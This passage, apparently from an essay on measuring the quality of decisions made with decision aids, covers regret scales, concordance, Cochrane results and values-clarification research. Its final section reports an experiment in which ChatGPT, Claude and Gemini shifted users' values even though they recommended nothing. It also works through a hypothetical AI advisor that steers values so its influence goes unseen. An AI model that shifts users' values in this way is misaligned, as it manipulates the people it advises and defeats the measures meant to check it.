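The cohort cannot show that being informed and getting the preferred treatment caused these differences, because patients were not randomly assigned to either. Patients who do well on a knowledge test may also have more education, more money and more help at home. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, the joint affected, surgery and initial quality of life, but this cannot remove every difference between the groups.

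Events after the first survey could also have caused both a mismatch and a bad result. Suppose 200 patients would rather avoid surgery. Forty of them get much worse, and 30 of those have an operation, as do 10 of the other 160. Suppose also that 30% of the patients who get much worse report regret, compared with 5% of the rest, whether or not they have surgery. About 24% of the 40 patients who had the operation would then report regret, compared with about 7% of the 160 who avoided it. This gap would be larger than the one in the cohort, even though receiving the preferred treatment had no effect on regret. Adjusting for quality of life at the start would not help, because the decline came later.

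In *Assessing the quality of shared decision making for elective orthopedic surgery*, Valentine, Cha and colleagues (2021) looked for the same link in routine care. They sent a survey to 875 people who had recently had a joint replacement or spine surgery at one of four hospitals, and analysed 646 replies. Since every patient had undergone surgery, they counted a decision as informed and patient-centred if the patient passed the knowledge test and reported a clear preference for surgery. The pass mark was 60% for joint patients and 40% for spine patients.

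Among joint patients, 70% met this standard, and their physical health and function improved more than those of the other joint patients. Among spine patients, 41% met it. They fared no better than other spine patients in general physical health, and their physical function improved less. Valentine and colleagues suggest that this unexpected result may be due to the sample, because the earlier cohort also included patients who had not had surgery. The survey did not measure regret, so it is not evidence for or against the gap between 5% and 15%.

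The result for joint patients is also open to doubt, because they reported their preference a median of 22 weeks after the operation. A good outcome, such as climbing stairs without pain for the first time in years, may have led them to report a clear preference for surgery. The same bias should have affected the spine patients, though, so it cannot explain the whole pattern.

### Choosing a poster with and without reasons

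Researchers can establish causes by experiment when a decision is minor enough for them to interfere with it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, showed five posters to 43 women at the University of Virginia. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then rated the posters and, while nobody was watching, picked one to take home as an unexpected gift.

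Twenty of the 21 women who had not analysed their reasons took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. An experimenter telephoned the women about 25 days later and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. On an index of these answers, where 0 is about average, the women who had analysed their reasons scored −0.26 and the others 0.26.

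Wilson and colleagues think people find it hard to say why they like a Monet but easy to say why they like a funny picture of a cat. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and their ratings then closely matched their written reasons (an average correlation of 0.93). In the researchers' view, the reasons faded over the next few weeks and the women's usual taste returned.

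The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the drop in satisfaction. If women were less happy because analysing their reasons had led them to choose the wrong poster, those who analysed their reasons and still took a painting should have been as happy as women in the control group who took one. They scored −0.10, compared with 0.23 in the control group. Both groups were small and were defined by which poster the women chose, so the comparison is only suggestive. The effect also seemed concentrated among women who had taken few art courses, but the difference between them and the other women was not statistically significant.

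Later experiments give the result mixed support. In *On the benefits of thinking unconsciously* (2006), Dijksterhuis and van Olden also measured satisfaction with posters, and found that people who were distracted before choosing were more satisfied than people who had thought carefully. But according to Brain Blogger's *When To Think Less About Your Choices* (2014), another group, apparently people who chose at once, were no more satisfied than the careful thinkers. The wider claim that distraction improves difficult choices is controversial, and Nieuwenstein and van Rijn note in *The unconscious thought advantage* (2012) that many studies have failed to reproduce it. Wilson and colleagues compared analysing reasons with not analysing them, so those failures do not directly contradict their finding, but an experiment with 43 people needs stronger support than these later studies provide.

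An earlier pair of experiments is closer to what decision aids do. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students rated strawberry jams and 243 considered which college courses to take. Students who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert opinion about both the jams and the courses. Another group in the course experiment evaluated every attribute of every course, much as a decision aid might ask them to, and their choices also agreed less with expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler suggest that rating many attributes can make the options seem more alike. However, agreement with experts is a poor standard for a personal choice. Wilson and colleagues later acknowledged that there is no harm in preferring a different jam from the experts if you enjoy it.

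### What this means for aids that spell out tradeoffs

These results do not show that people should choose treatments by instinct. People react to a Monet as soon as they see it, and that reaction is most of what matters when choosing a poster, but nobody has a reliable reaction to an 8% risk of dying in an operation until they have read the number and thought about it. Wilson and colleagues say that analysing reasons should be harmless for something like a can opener, because people can easily explain what they like about one.

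Many personal decisions have features of both. The woman with the job offer can explain the appeal of the salary, but may find it much harder to say why the new city depressed her when she visited. If an aid asks her to justify each option, she may give too much weight to the salary because it is easy to defend. Most people who use a decision aid are new to the subject, so the finding about art courses is also a concern, though a tentative one.

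A concordance score might not detect the problem. The women's written reasons predicted which poster they took, so a researcher who treated those reasons as their values would have found a good match. The researchers learned that the women were less happy with their choice only by telephoning them weeks later. An aid could reduce this risk by asking for people's first reaction before the exercise and showing it to them afterwards. If it differs from the preference they reached through the exercise, they can consider whether the exercise corrected a mistake or left something out. Wilson and colleagues also cite evidence that focusing on a feeling, without trying to explain it, does not disrupt attitudes in the same way. This is a reason to let users imagine living with each option as well as fill in a table of weights.

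### Life decisions by coin toss

Jobs and marriages are harder to replace than posters. In *Heads or Tails* (2020), the economist Steven Levitt partly randomized such decisions by offering to toss a coin for people who could not make up their minds. Visitors to a website chose a question, such as whether to quit their job, and the site used a simulated coin toss to tell them either to make the change or to keep things as they were for at least two months. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses in about a year. Levitt surveyed participants after two and six months, and also surveyed friends or relatives whom some of them had named.

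After two months, 63% of those who replied had followed the result of their coin toss, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. The toss had less influence on decisions that independent raters considered important, such as quitting a job, ending a relationship or going back to school. For these, people whose toss came up in favor of change were about 11 percentage points more likely to make the change than people whose toss came up against it.

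People who made a change were happier than people who did not, but that comparison has the same weakness as the orthopaedic cohort. Levitt therefore used the coin to estimate the effect of changing:

effect = (average happiness if told to change − average happiness if told to stay) / (share who changed if told to − share who changed if told to stay).

The calculation assumes that the coin affects happiness only by affecting what people do. For important decisions, making a change raised happiness six months later by an estimated 2.15 points on what appears to be a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval about 0.9 to 3.4). The estimate at two months was 0.55 points and not statistically significant. For less important decisions, such as whether to dye one's hair, making a change had no clear effect on happiness at either time.

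The visitors had come because they felt torn. If their options had been equally good, those who changed and those who stayed should have been about equally happy on average. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about big changes. A person can therefore feel that two options are tied when one of them would make them happier. The same may be true of someone with a high decisional conflict score who appears to be in equipoise.

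### How much the coin can show

People told to change were only about 0.24 points happier on average than people told to stay. Levitt divided this by the 11-percentage-point difference in how many changed to get the estimate of 2.15. This division would also multiply any other effect of the coin on happiness by about nine. If hearing "stay" disappointed people enough to lower their average happiness by 0.1 points, whatever they then did, the estimate would rise by 0.9. For quitting a job, where the coin changed behaviour by only 7 percentage points, the estimated gain was 5.2 points, which is hard to believe on a ten-point scale.

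The participants were also unusual. Most had heard of the experiment through *Freakonomics*, the popular economics brand that Levitt co-founded, and they tended to be young, male and well educated. They were willing to consider letting a coin settle a major decision. The result applies to the people whose behaviour the coin changed, so it doesn't show how divorce would affect a happily married couple.

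Many participants did not reply, and those who did may not have told the truth. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), an earlier version of the study, used the friends' reports to check for these problems. Of the participants whose friends said they had followed the coin, 86% answered the two-month survey themselves, compared with 80% of those whose friends said they had not. Levitt calculated that such differences might account for a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on behaviour. He found no sign of a more damaging bias, in which happy people would be especially likely to reply if the coin had come up for change. Friends' ratings also supported the simple finding that people who changed were happier, but there were too few ratings to check the estimate based on the coin.

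Levitt also asked people after two months whether they had made the correct decision, and whether they would decide the same way if they could go back. These questions resemble statements on the Decision Regret Scale. People's belief that they had decided correctly correlated only 0.18 with their happiness at the time and 0.10 with their happiness four months later. For less important decisions, making a change clearly increased this belief but did not make people happier. A minor decision such as getting a tattoo would probably not affect happiness much anyway, and the correlations were somewhat higher for important decisions, but people's judgment of a decision is still a poor measure of how their lives are going.

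### What low regret can hide

Luck affects regret even when people decide equally well. Suppose appendicitis patients who take antibiotics score 10 on the regret scale if they keep their appendix and 35 if they later lose it. With the Finnish failure rate of 44.3%, the average is 21. If only 30% had lost their appendix, the average would have been 17.5, even though everyone had made the same decision in the same way. The scale's statement about whether the decision was wise is also open to the outcome bias seen in the experiments on bypass surgery. *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts* describes research in which people felt more regret when they could easily imagine a better result, even if their decision had been reasonable.

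A large randomized trial reduces this problem, because good and bad luck should be about equally common in both groups. But if an aid changes which treatment people choose, it also changes what can go wrong and when. People tend to regret their actions at first and their failures to act in the long term. An aid that leads more patients to have surgery could therefore look worse after a month than after several years.

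Regret is often so low that an aid has little room to reduce it. In *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, the average regret score was 11.7, and 43% of patients scored 0. With that average and spread of scores, a trial would need roughly 400 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an aid that cut regret by a quarter. In *Do patients regret having in-office vocal fold injections for glottic insufficiency?*, a study of a treatment for voice problems, 61% scored 0. The share with no regret also depends on the questionnaire. Among spinal surgery patients in *Psychological distress does not predict decisional regret in patients undergoing spinal reconstruction*, 41% had no regret on the five-item scale, but 63% had none on a single question. Patients score 0 on the scale only if they give the most favourable answer to all five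 items, so a slight reservation on any item counts as some regret.

People may also come to like whatever they chose. Wilson and colleagues mention experiments in which people rated an option more highly after picking it, supposedly to relieve the discomfort of giving up the alternatives. This explanation needs some caution, because *When replication fails* (Sleegers, 2024) discusses a large, failed attempt to reproduce a different classic experiment on self-justification. Even without self-justification, people adapt, and they do so more readily when they cannot change the result. Removing an appendix is permanent, whereas a patient who took antibiotics can still have surgery later. The scale might therefore slightly favour surgery, regardless of which treatment suited the patient.

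People seldom regret missing an option they never heard about, and this is the most serious problem with judging an advisor by regret. In the survey by Valentine and colleagues, 57% of joint replacement patients reported that their surgeon had not discussed treatment without surgery. If the operation went well, such a patient may be content and never learn that exercises might have been enough. Patients who learn about the alternative from a decision aid can regret not choosing it. Similarly, someone who feels fine a month after following an AI advisor's suggestion cannot compare this with how they would have felt after choosing differently. Levitt could make that comparison for a group only because the coin toss led similar people to make different choices.

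### Regret as a warning sign

Regret is still worth measuring, partly because it is unpleasant in itself and partly because high scores can identify people who need help. In *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, a survey of 1,373 Canadians about their most difficult treatment decision, 49.7% scored above 25. Those whose hardest decision was whether to stop treatment had the highest average, at 41. *Decision regret in patients with head-and-neck cancer undergoing radiotherapy* found scores above 25 in 39% of patients. These figures suggest where clinicians should ask what went wrong, but they do not show that the patients decided badly, since their illnesses and treatments can be miserable whatever they choose.

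In a trial, an increase in regret deserves more attention than a decrease. If strong regret rose from 5% to 15% among people who used an aid, researchers should find out why before recommending it, even if knowledge and concordance had improved. The aid might have led people to choose for reasons they did not really hold, or told them about a good alternative that the control group never discovered. Low regret is much weaker evidence of success. The Cochrane reviewers' pooled result shows no clear effect of aids on regret, which is therefore some reassurance about harm but does not show that aids fail to help.

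Regret scores could be a more useful warning if researchers asked people what they regret. One patient might be sorry that the appendicitis came back but say they would choose antibiotics again, given the information available at the time. Another might have recovered fully from surgery but be angry that nobody mentioned antibiotics beforehand. The second patient has found a fault in the advice, but could easily have the lower regret score.

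## What 209 trials show when the measures are set side by side

The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* pooled trials that compared an aid with usual care, which could mean general information, a summary of a clinical guideline or nothing. It put scores for knowledge, decisional conflict and regret on scales from 0 to 100. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a person's choice fits their values, it calculated a risk ratio, which is the share of aid users with the outcome divided by the share of people given usual care who had it.

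The table also gives the results with usual care and I², the percentage of the variation between trials that chance does not explain. Both come from *Evidence Profile Q1*, a summary of the review that the Registered Nurses' Association of Ontario (RNAO) wrote for a guideline.

| Outcome | Usual care | Effect of an aid (95% confidence interval) | Trials | I² | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
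| Knowledge | 58.6 | +11.9 points (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 | 92% | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 24% | Risk ratio 1.94 (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 | 87% | High |
| Feeling uninformed | 31.6 | −10.0 points (−12.3 to −7.7) | 58 | 92% | High |
| Feeling unclear about values | 28.8 | −7.9 points (−9.7 to −6.0) | 55 | 88% | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 23% | Risk ratio 0.72 (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 | 55% | High |
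| Concordance between informed values and choice | 28% | Risk ratio 1.75 (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 | 92% | Moderate |
| Regret | 15.6 | −1.2 points (−3.1 to 0.6) | 22 | 80% | High |

The gain in knowledge is equivalent to slightly more than one extra correct answer on a ten-question test. On the regret scale, moving one of the five answers by one step changes the score by 5 points, so the average difference is equivalent to a quarter of patients moving one answer by one step. Fewer aid users left the decision to their clinician, but the share who said they had decided jointly did not change (risk ratio 0.98), although aids are supposed to support shared decisions.

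The rows cover different sets of aids. Researchers measured knowledge in about half of the 209 trials, but concordance and regret in only about a tenth each. They also measured regret 6 to 24 months after the decision, but most other outcomes soon after people used the aid.

### What the concordance result counts

With a decision aid, 2,199 of 4,860 people (45%) made a concordant choice, compared with 1,247 of 4,517 (28%) with usual care. Those totals give a ratio of 1.64, but the reviewers report 1.75 because they weighted the trials instead of adding up their participants. RNAO translates the 1.75 into 20 more concordant choices per 100 people, with a range from 12 to 31.

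The reviewers' figure of 28% is the share of patients who normally make a choice that agrees with their *informed* values, so it does not show how many get an option that suits them. Many trials measured this agreement with the informed-choice index, which counts anyone who fails the knowledge test as a failure, however well their choice fits their values. In the prenatal screening study described earlier, which measured only whether choices fitted values, the rate without the digital aid was 92.7%.

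Munro, Stacey and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing Treatments Congruent with Values*, examined the instruments used in an earlier set of Cochrane trials. Of the 18 trials that measured concordance, 8 used the informed-choice index, 7 used various other methods, and 3 did not describe their method clearly. Among the 11 trials with usable numbers, the concordance rate without an aid ranged from 12.2% to 67%. The lowest figure is presumably from the Australian trial of bowel screening, where the researchers reported that 21 of the 172 people with the government booklet (12.2%) made an informed choice.

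Better knowledge could therefore produce much of the concordance result without anyone choosing differently. Suppose knowledge scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, and the pass mark is 65. With the average scores in the table, 37% of people with usual care and 61% of people with an aid would pass. If 70% of those who pass in each group choose in line with their attitude, 26% of the usual-care group and 43% of the aid group make an informed choice, a ratio of about 1.6. The standard deviation, pass mark and 70% match rate are assumptions, but the results are close to the 28% and 45% the reviewers found.

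The bowel-screening trial is a real case of this, since its whole gain in informed choice came from better knowledge.

Munro and colleagues pooled the eight trials that used the index and found a risk ratio of 1.48 (1.01 to 2.16). The three trials that used other methods and could be pooled showed no statistically significant effect. Three trials are too few to rule out an effect, and in the heart-pump trial, patients' stated choices followed their values more closely with the aid. Still, the evidence that aids help people make choices that are both informed and concordant is much better than the evidence that they bring choices closer to values.

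### Three estimates and a higher rating

Estimates of the effect on concordance have varied as reviewers added and removed trials.

| Review | Trials | Usual care | With an aid | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munro and colleagues, all methods | 11 | 38.2% | 49.5% | Not pooled |
| Munro and colleagues, informed-choice index only | 8 | – | – | 1.48 |
| Cochrane, 2017 | 10 | 28.9% | 59.5% | 2.06 |
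| Cochrane, 2024 | 21 | 27.6% | 45.2% | 1.75 |

Munro and colleagues described the effect as small but thought it might be an underestimate. The jump by 2017 may be partly due to the choice of comparison. Munro's team took their trials from the 2014 edition of the Cochrane review, which included studies comparing detailed aids with simpler ones. The reviewers removed 28 such studies for the 2017 edition. People already learn something from a simple aid, so a detailed one improves on it less than it improves on usual care.

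In 2017 the reviewers rated their certainty about concordance as low because the estimate was imprecise, the trials disagreed, the evidence was indirect and there was no standard way to measure the outcome. In 2024 they rated it as moderate. They no longer marked it down for disagreement between trials, because the results generally pointed in the same direction, but they did so for signs of publication bias. Researchers can look for this bias by plotting trials by size and result. Small trials should scatter evenly around the average, and a lopsided plot may mean that small trials with disappointing results are missing. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, a summary for the public, gives another reason for the moderate rating: only a small share of the trials reported concordance at all.

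The higher rating seems a little generous, because the reviewers were still combining different instruments, and an I² of 92% means nearly all the variation between results reflects real differences in the aids, patients, decisions or measures. But the estimate is more precise than it was, and it doesn't depend on the weakest trials, since removing three with a high risk of bias raises the ratio to 1.96.

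The I² for knowledge is just as high as for concordance, and the reviewers treated it the same way for both outcomes. But in the 2017 edition, 46 of 52 trials showed a statistically significant improvement in knowledge, while Munro and colleagues found a significant difference in concordance in only 4 of their 18. Trial size may explain part of that contrast, but it remains unclear whether a given aid improves concordance at all, whereas the open question for knowledge is mostly how much an aid helps.

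### Why regret hardly changes

The pooled result shows little change in regret, which may seem surprising if aids leave people much better informed and more of them choose in line with their values. There are several possible explanations, and the numbers allow a rough test of some of them.

One possible explanation for the small fall in regret is that regret is low to begin with. Its average with usual care was 15.6, about half the average for feeling uninformed. But as a share of its starting level, regret still fell by only 8%, compared with 32% for feeling uninformed and 27% for feeling unclear about values. The low starting point does not seem to be the whole explanation, although the interval for regret is wide enough to include a fall of 20%.

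The result also depends somewhat on which trials the reviewers include. Without five trials at high risk of bias, regret fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −5.16 to −0.01. RNAO calls this similar to the main result. The size of the effect is similar, but the interval now just excludes zero. It is safer to conclude that aids have at most a small effect on average regret than that they have none.

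Perhaps aids also change too few choices to affect regret. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* pooled 42 trials and found that 46.7% of patients with decision support chose the invasive treatment, compared with 47.9% of those without it. If nearly all patients have the treatment they would have had without an aid, they will mostly get the same results and have the same reasons to be pleased or sorry.

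But changes in opposite directions can cancel out in these totals. If an aid led 10 patients in 100 to give up surgery and 9 others to choose it, the share choosing surgery would fall by one percentage point, even though 19 people had changed their treatment. A good aid might well do this, since it should move people towards whichever option suits them. Aids have clearer effects on some other decisions. In the 2017 edition, aids made men less likely to choose a blood test for prostate cancer (risk ratio 0.88, from 10 trials) and made people with diabetes more likely to start a new medicine (1.65, from 4 small trials).

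When there are two options and people's values stay the same, each extra match between values and choices requires someone to choose differently. An 18-point rise in the plain match would therefore mean that at least 18 people in 100 had changed their choice. The surgery trials could fit with that only if about as many people switched to surgery as away from it. They fit more easily with the idea that much of the gain in concordance comes from knowledge, although the two reviews cover different decisions.

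The strongest explanation is probably that even a valuable improvement for a minority barely changes the average. Suppose people who make an informed, concordant choice score 10 points lower on the regret scale than everyone else, and that the choice causes the whole gap. If 18 more people in 100 make such a choice, average regret falls by only 1.8 points, well within the interval that the Cochrane reviewers report. The gap would have to be about 17 points for average regret to fall by 3.1 points, the edge of the interval. The pooled result for regret is therefore no evidence that concordance is worthless.

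Measuring knowledge and regret at different times could also affect the comparison. In the heart-pump trial, the aid's advantage in knowledge had disappeared after a month, so comparing knowledge measured immediately with regret measured a year later can overstate how much more the aid improves knowledge. In the breast-screening trial, though, women given the aid still knew more after two years. Regret may also take time to change. Witteman and colleagues mention a trial in which an exercise for clarifying values reduced regret, but not until a year after treatment.

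Patients can also do better on later measures without being clearer about their values. Care That Fits' *Patient explicit consideration of tradeoffs* (2020) describes a study in which 35 of 135 patients used an online exercise about the benefits and harms of their treatment. They were no clearer about their values than the other patients, but later felt less regret and were less affected by faecal incontinence and sexual problems six months after treatment. They had agreed to receive the exercise rather than being randomly assigned to it, so they may have differed from the others from the start. The exercise is unlikely to have made the side effects milder, though it may have prepared patients for them.

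### What a values exercise adds

The Cochrane results cover whole aids, so they cannot show how much the values exercise contributes. Witteman and colleagues examined its contribution in 33 articles on trials of 43 explicit methods. The comparison groups either did no exercise or received only a description of the options that might help them think about their values.

In the 11 trials that reported how many people chose against their stated values, the exercises reduced these discordant choices by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). Results were fairly consistent across these trials (I² = 28%). In 14 trials, the exercises also reduced decisional conflict by 0.2 standard deviations, or 3 to 4 points if the standard deviation is 18.

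Four points is far less than the 18-point difference between the Cochrane groups. The two figures measure different effects, one of adding an exercise to information and the other of replacing usual care with an entire aid. But they suggest that information, and the requirement that people be informed, account for most of the Cochrane result.

Multicriteria decision analysis did better on concordance than the other methods. Witteman and colleagues recommend that developers consider it, but warn that its advantage may reflect "similarities between the process and the outcome", because the exercise shows people which option fits their stated values, and researchers then check whether people chose an option that fits.

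### When an aid sets its own test

If a researcher scores choices with the aid's own totals, the woman with the job offer counts as concordant when she follows the display and stays. If the aid had left out disruption, she would have counted as concordant for moving.

The effect on a whole trial is easy to calculate. Let *c* be the share of people who would choose the better-scoring option without seeing the totals, and *f* the share who simply follow the display. Then

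concordance with the display = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *c*.

If *c* is 78% and 18% of people follow the display, concordance rises to 82%, which accounts for the whole 4-point effect. The formula holds even if the ratings are meaningless. If a display picked one of two options at random and a fifth of users followed it, concordance with its picks would rise from 50% to 60%.

The gain may still be real, since people may follow the display because it has reminded them of something they care about. To find out, researchers need a record of people's values from outside the exercise.

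Witteman, Julien and colleagues (2020), in *What Helps People Make Values-Congruent Medical Decisions?*, came close to this. They tested 11 strategies in six online experiments with almost 6,700 Americans. Every participant faced the same imaginary choice between two operations for colon cancer. In the largest experiment, with 2,033 people, participants first said whether they would rather die or have a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which stool passes into a bag. They then learned that the operations were identical except that one carried a 4% chance of a colostomy and the other an additional 4% chance of death.

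Without an exercise, 22% of participants preferred the operation that went against their earlier answer. A standard exercise made no real difference (23%), but the most interactive one reduced the figure to 14%.

Because the two bad outcomes were equally likely, someone who would rather have a colostomy than die has a clear reason to choose the first operation. Few preference-sensitive decisions have such a clear answer once a person has stated one value. The exercise probably corrected mistakes here, and the result is better evidence than a score that the aid calculates for itself. It is weaker evidence about decisions like the job offer, where the answer depends on which attributes are on the list and how the program combines them.

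Across the experiments, strategies that used a model to show people which option fitted their values increased concordance. Lists of pros and cons and plain rating scales reduced decisional conflict but did not increase concordance, so they would have looked successful in a trial that measured only conflict. Witteman and colleagues conclude that decisional conflict is not a suitable substitute for concordance.

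*Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey of about 800 patients in family practices, suggests that rating scales help so little because they let people call everything extremely important, which doesn't help when they have to give something up. When patients rated statements about care near the end of life, living as long as possible and being comfortable both got a median rating of 10 out of 10. The ratings of some values were barely related to the treatments patients preferred.

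### How far the advantage holds up

The participants in these experiments did not have cancer. Witteman and colleagues gave them an imaginary decision for ethical reasons, because they suspected that some of the strategies would lead people to choose badly. Of the 43 trials in their meta-analysis, 22 involved real decisions, 18 involved hypothetical ones and three were unclear. They found no difference between real and hypothetical decisions, but acknowledged that the hypothetical ones heavily influenced the main results.

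The meta-analysis includes the colon cancer experiments, under four different kinds of exercise, so the two publications do not independently support each other. In one trial about a real decision, an exercise based on decision analysis had no effect on concordance among 407 parents who were deciding whether their child should have a flu vaccine.

Witteman and colleagues found no significant difference between methods that show people the best-fitting option and methods that don't. A difference would be expected if this feedback were the only reason for the advantage, but 11 trials are too few for a sensitive test. Five studies that compared exercises directly did favour the ones that gave this feedback.

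The lung cancer experiment by Yılmaz and colleagues is a partial counterexample. Participants who judged pairs of treatments saw which attributes mattered most to them, but not which real treatment fitted those priorities. Their preferences were still more concordant with their values than those of people who did no exercise, and following a recommendation cannot explain that. However, the two groups were scored differently, which could explain the result.

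In a newer review, *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* (2026), van Til, Peay and colleagues are more doubtful about the whole approach. They examined 50 studies of exercises that put numbers on people's preferences. Only 13 were experiments, and 28 just described how an exercise was developed or how users experienced it. In 18 studies, users saw how well real options fitted their preferences, sometimes in words like "your best match is…". Users could add their own attributes in only three studies.

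People generally liked the exercises, but evidence that they improved decisions was limited and mixed. Only three of seven controlled comparisons found less decisional conflict with the exercise than with information alone or a less explicit exercise. Eleven studies assessed concordance in some form, but only two recorded people's intended treatment both before and after the exercise. One was the set of colon cancer experiments, in which showing people the best-fitting option increased concordance. In the other, concordance rose after a rating exercise that showed people nothing about their preferences.

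van Til and colleagues say explicitly that they cannot confirm the earlier finding that showing people more about their own preferences makes their choices more concordant. They did not pool results or grade the quality of the studies, so their review does not refute the 4-point effect. It also covers a different range of exercises, without pros-and-cons lists or open discussions, and includes studies that were not randomized.

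On the narrower question of whether aids should calculate a best match, their caution seems justified. The best evidence for doing so comes from an imaginary choice with one clearly relevant value. To find out whether an aid leads people to better choices in real decisions with several attributes, or only to the options it has picked, researchers would need to elicit people's values separately from the aid and before they see its recommendation.

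## When the advisor changes the values it is measured against

Recording values before any advice matters even more if the advice can change those values. If a conversation with an AI advisor pushes someone's values and choice in the same direction, concordance stays high no matter how the advisor behaved.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether values shift even when the advisor recommends nothing. They preregistered their research questions and recruited 200 US adults.

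### A conversation without a recommendation

The experiment had three phases. In each, participants read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice to the poster, and then answered a questionnaire about their own values. One poster wondered whether to take a better-paid job in another city, leaving a place they and their partner both liked. Another was an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship whose stepfather wanted him to study law. The third provided most of the care for a younger sibling and had just signed a lease two hours away. Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations to other people, and the order of the dilemmas varied between participants.

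Only the second phase involved AI. The researchers randomly assigned 150 participants to talk the dilemma through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. All three models had the same instructions to act as a "thinking partner", advocate no values and leave the recommendation to the participant. The other 50 read a fixed text, compiled from the same models' output, that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

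The questionnaire was a shortened form of the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire. It describes 19 people, and participants rate how much each one is like them, from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each participant's average rating, so that the scores showed what mattered more or less to that person, and then calculated

personal focus = average for personal values − average for social values.

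The personal values were openness to change and self-enhancement, which includes achievement and power. The social values were concern for others and conservation, which includes security and tradition.

In the second phase, personal focus rose more with each model than with the fixed text, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations (*d*). All the groups had started on the social side of the scale, and the three that talked to a model crossed to the personal side. Self-enhancement accounted for most of the shift. Concern for others hardly fell in the ratings not adjusted for each person's average, so participants had mainly come to give success more weight.

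By the third phase, the differences from the fixed-text group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. Roughly a third of this narrowing came from the fixed-text group, which had also moved towards personal focus. The rest came from the other groups moving back.

Participants also rated the AI on seven measures, including likeability, trust and the quality of its answers. Together these ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in how far people's values moved, which was not statistically significant. With 150 people the experiment could have missed a weak link, but a satisfaction survey would still have been a poor way to tell whose values had shifted.

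The cause of the shift in values is less clear. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier studies in which commercial models' answers reflected the priorities of Western, educated and wealthy populations, who put more weight on autonomy and achievement. The experiment did not test that explanation. People who talked to a model also spent about four minutes longer on the second phase, so some of the shift may have come from thinking harder about the dilemma rather than from the content of the model's answers.

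The experiment also differed from a personal decision because participants advised strangers and had nothing at stake. Their values might shift more or less if the job offer were their own. The researchers did not record which option participants recommended, so it is unknown whether the shift changed their advice. The shift faded quickly, but this is only partly reassuring because someone who accepts a job at the end of a conversation does so when the shift is largest.

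### One group of users, two concordance rates

Suppose 100 people ask an AI advisor whether to move to another city for a job. Before the conversation, 50 hold values that favour moving and the other 50 hold values that favour staying. The advisor dwells on career prospects, and 30 people whose values favoured staying now hold values that favour moving. Everyone then chooses in line with their current values.

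| | Moving | Staying | Choices that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values before the conversation | 50 | 50 | 70% |
| Values after the conversation | 80 | 20 | 100% |
| Choice | 80 | 20 | – |

Every choice matches the later values, but only 70 match the earlier ones. Those 70 were made by the 50 people who favoured moving all along and the 20 who still favoured staying. Correcting for chance agreement would not expose the problem, since a perfect match gives a kappa of 1.

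A leaflet might not change people's values, but 10 in 100 readers might misunderstand it and choose the wrong option. It would score 90% whether researchers measured values before or after people read it. The advisor would score 10 points higher than the leaflet in a trial that measured values afterwards, but 20 points lower in one that measured them beforehand.

The number of people choosing each option may also fail to reveal the advisor's influence. If it had swayed 15 people in each direction, perhaps by elaborating on whatever each user mentioned first, 50 would have chosen to move and 50 to stay, just as if it had influenced nobody. Concordance would still be 100% when measured against the later values and 70% against the earlier ones.

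Thirty people in 100 is a large effect. For a rough comparison, suppose that personal-focus scores in the experiment followed a bell curve and that talking to a model moved everyone by the average amount. The share of people on the personal side would rise from about a third to a half, with 17 in 100 changing sides. If people's choices depended only on which side they were on, concordance with their earlier values would be 83%. Real choices depend on many other things, so this gives only an idea of the scale.

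Trials of ordinary decision aids often measure values late. In the heart-pump trial, patients reported their values and their choice in the same survey. *Evaluating the feasibility of conducting a trial using a patient decision aid* studied people who were considering an implanted defibrillator. It measured their values after they had used the aid and found that 27 of 37 choices (73%) fitted those values. *Measuring decision quality* reports concordance of 89% among breast cancer survivors, who answered questions about their goals by post after treatment. By then, a woman may have come to care more about the goals that her operation served. Both figures may be correct, but they cannot show whether patients chose a treatment that fitted their values or changed their values to fit the treatment.

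If someone consults an assistant for years, the problem could spread to other measures. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that it may become hard to distinguish users whose lives have improved from users who have adapted to the assistant, and that such adaptation can make the original measures of well-being less useful.

### How people adjust their own weights

People also change the values they report when nobody is advising them. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) asked 80 students to imagine they were about to graduate and were looking for a marketing job. The students rated how desirable they found job features such as a cubicle or a short commute, and how much weight they gave to salary, holidays, office and commute. After an unrelated task, they received two job offers. One offered a private office and an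 18-minute commute, but a slightly below-average salary and little holiday. The other offered better pay and more holiday, but a cubicle and a 40-minute commute.

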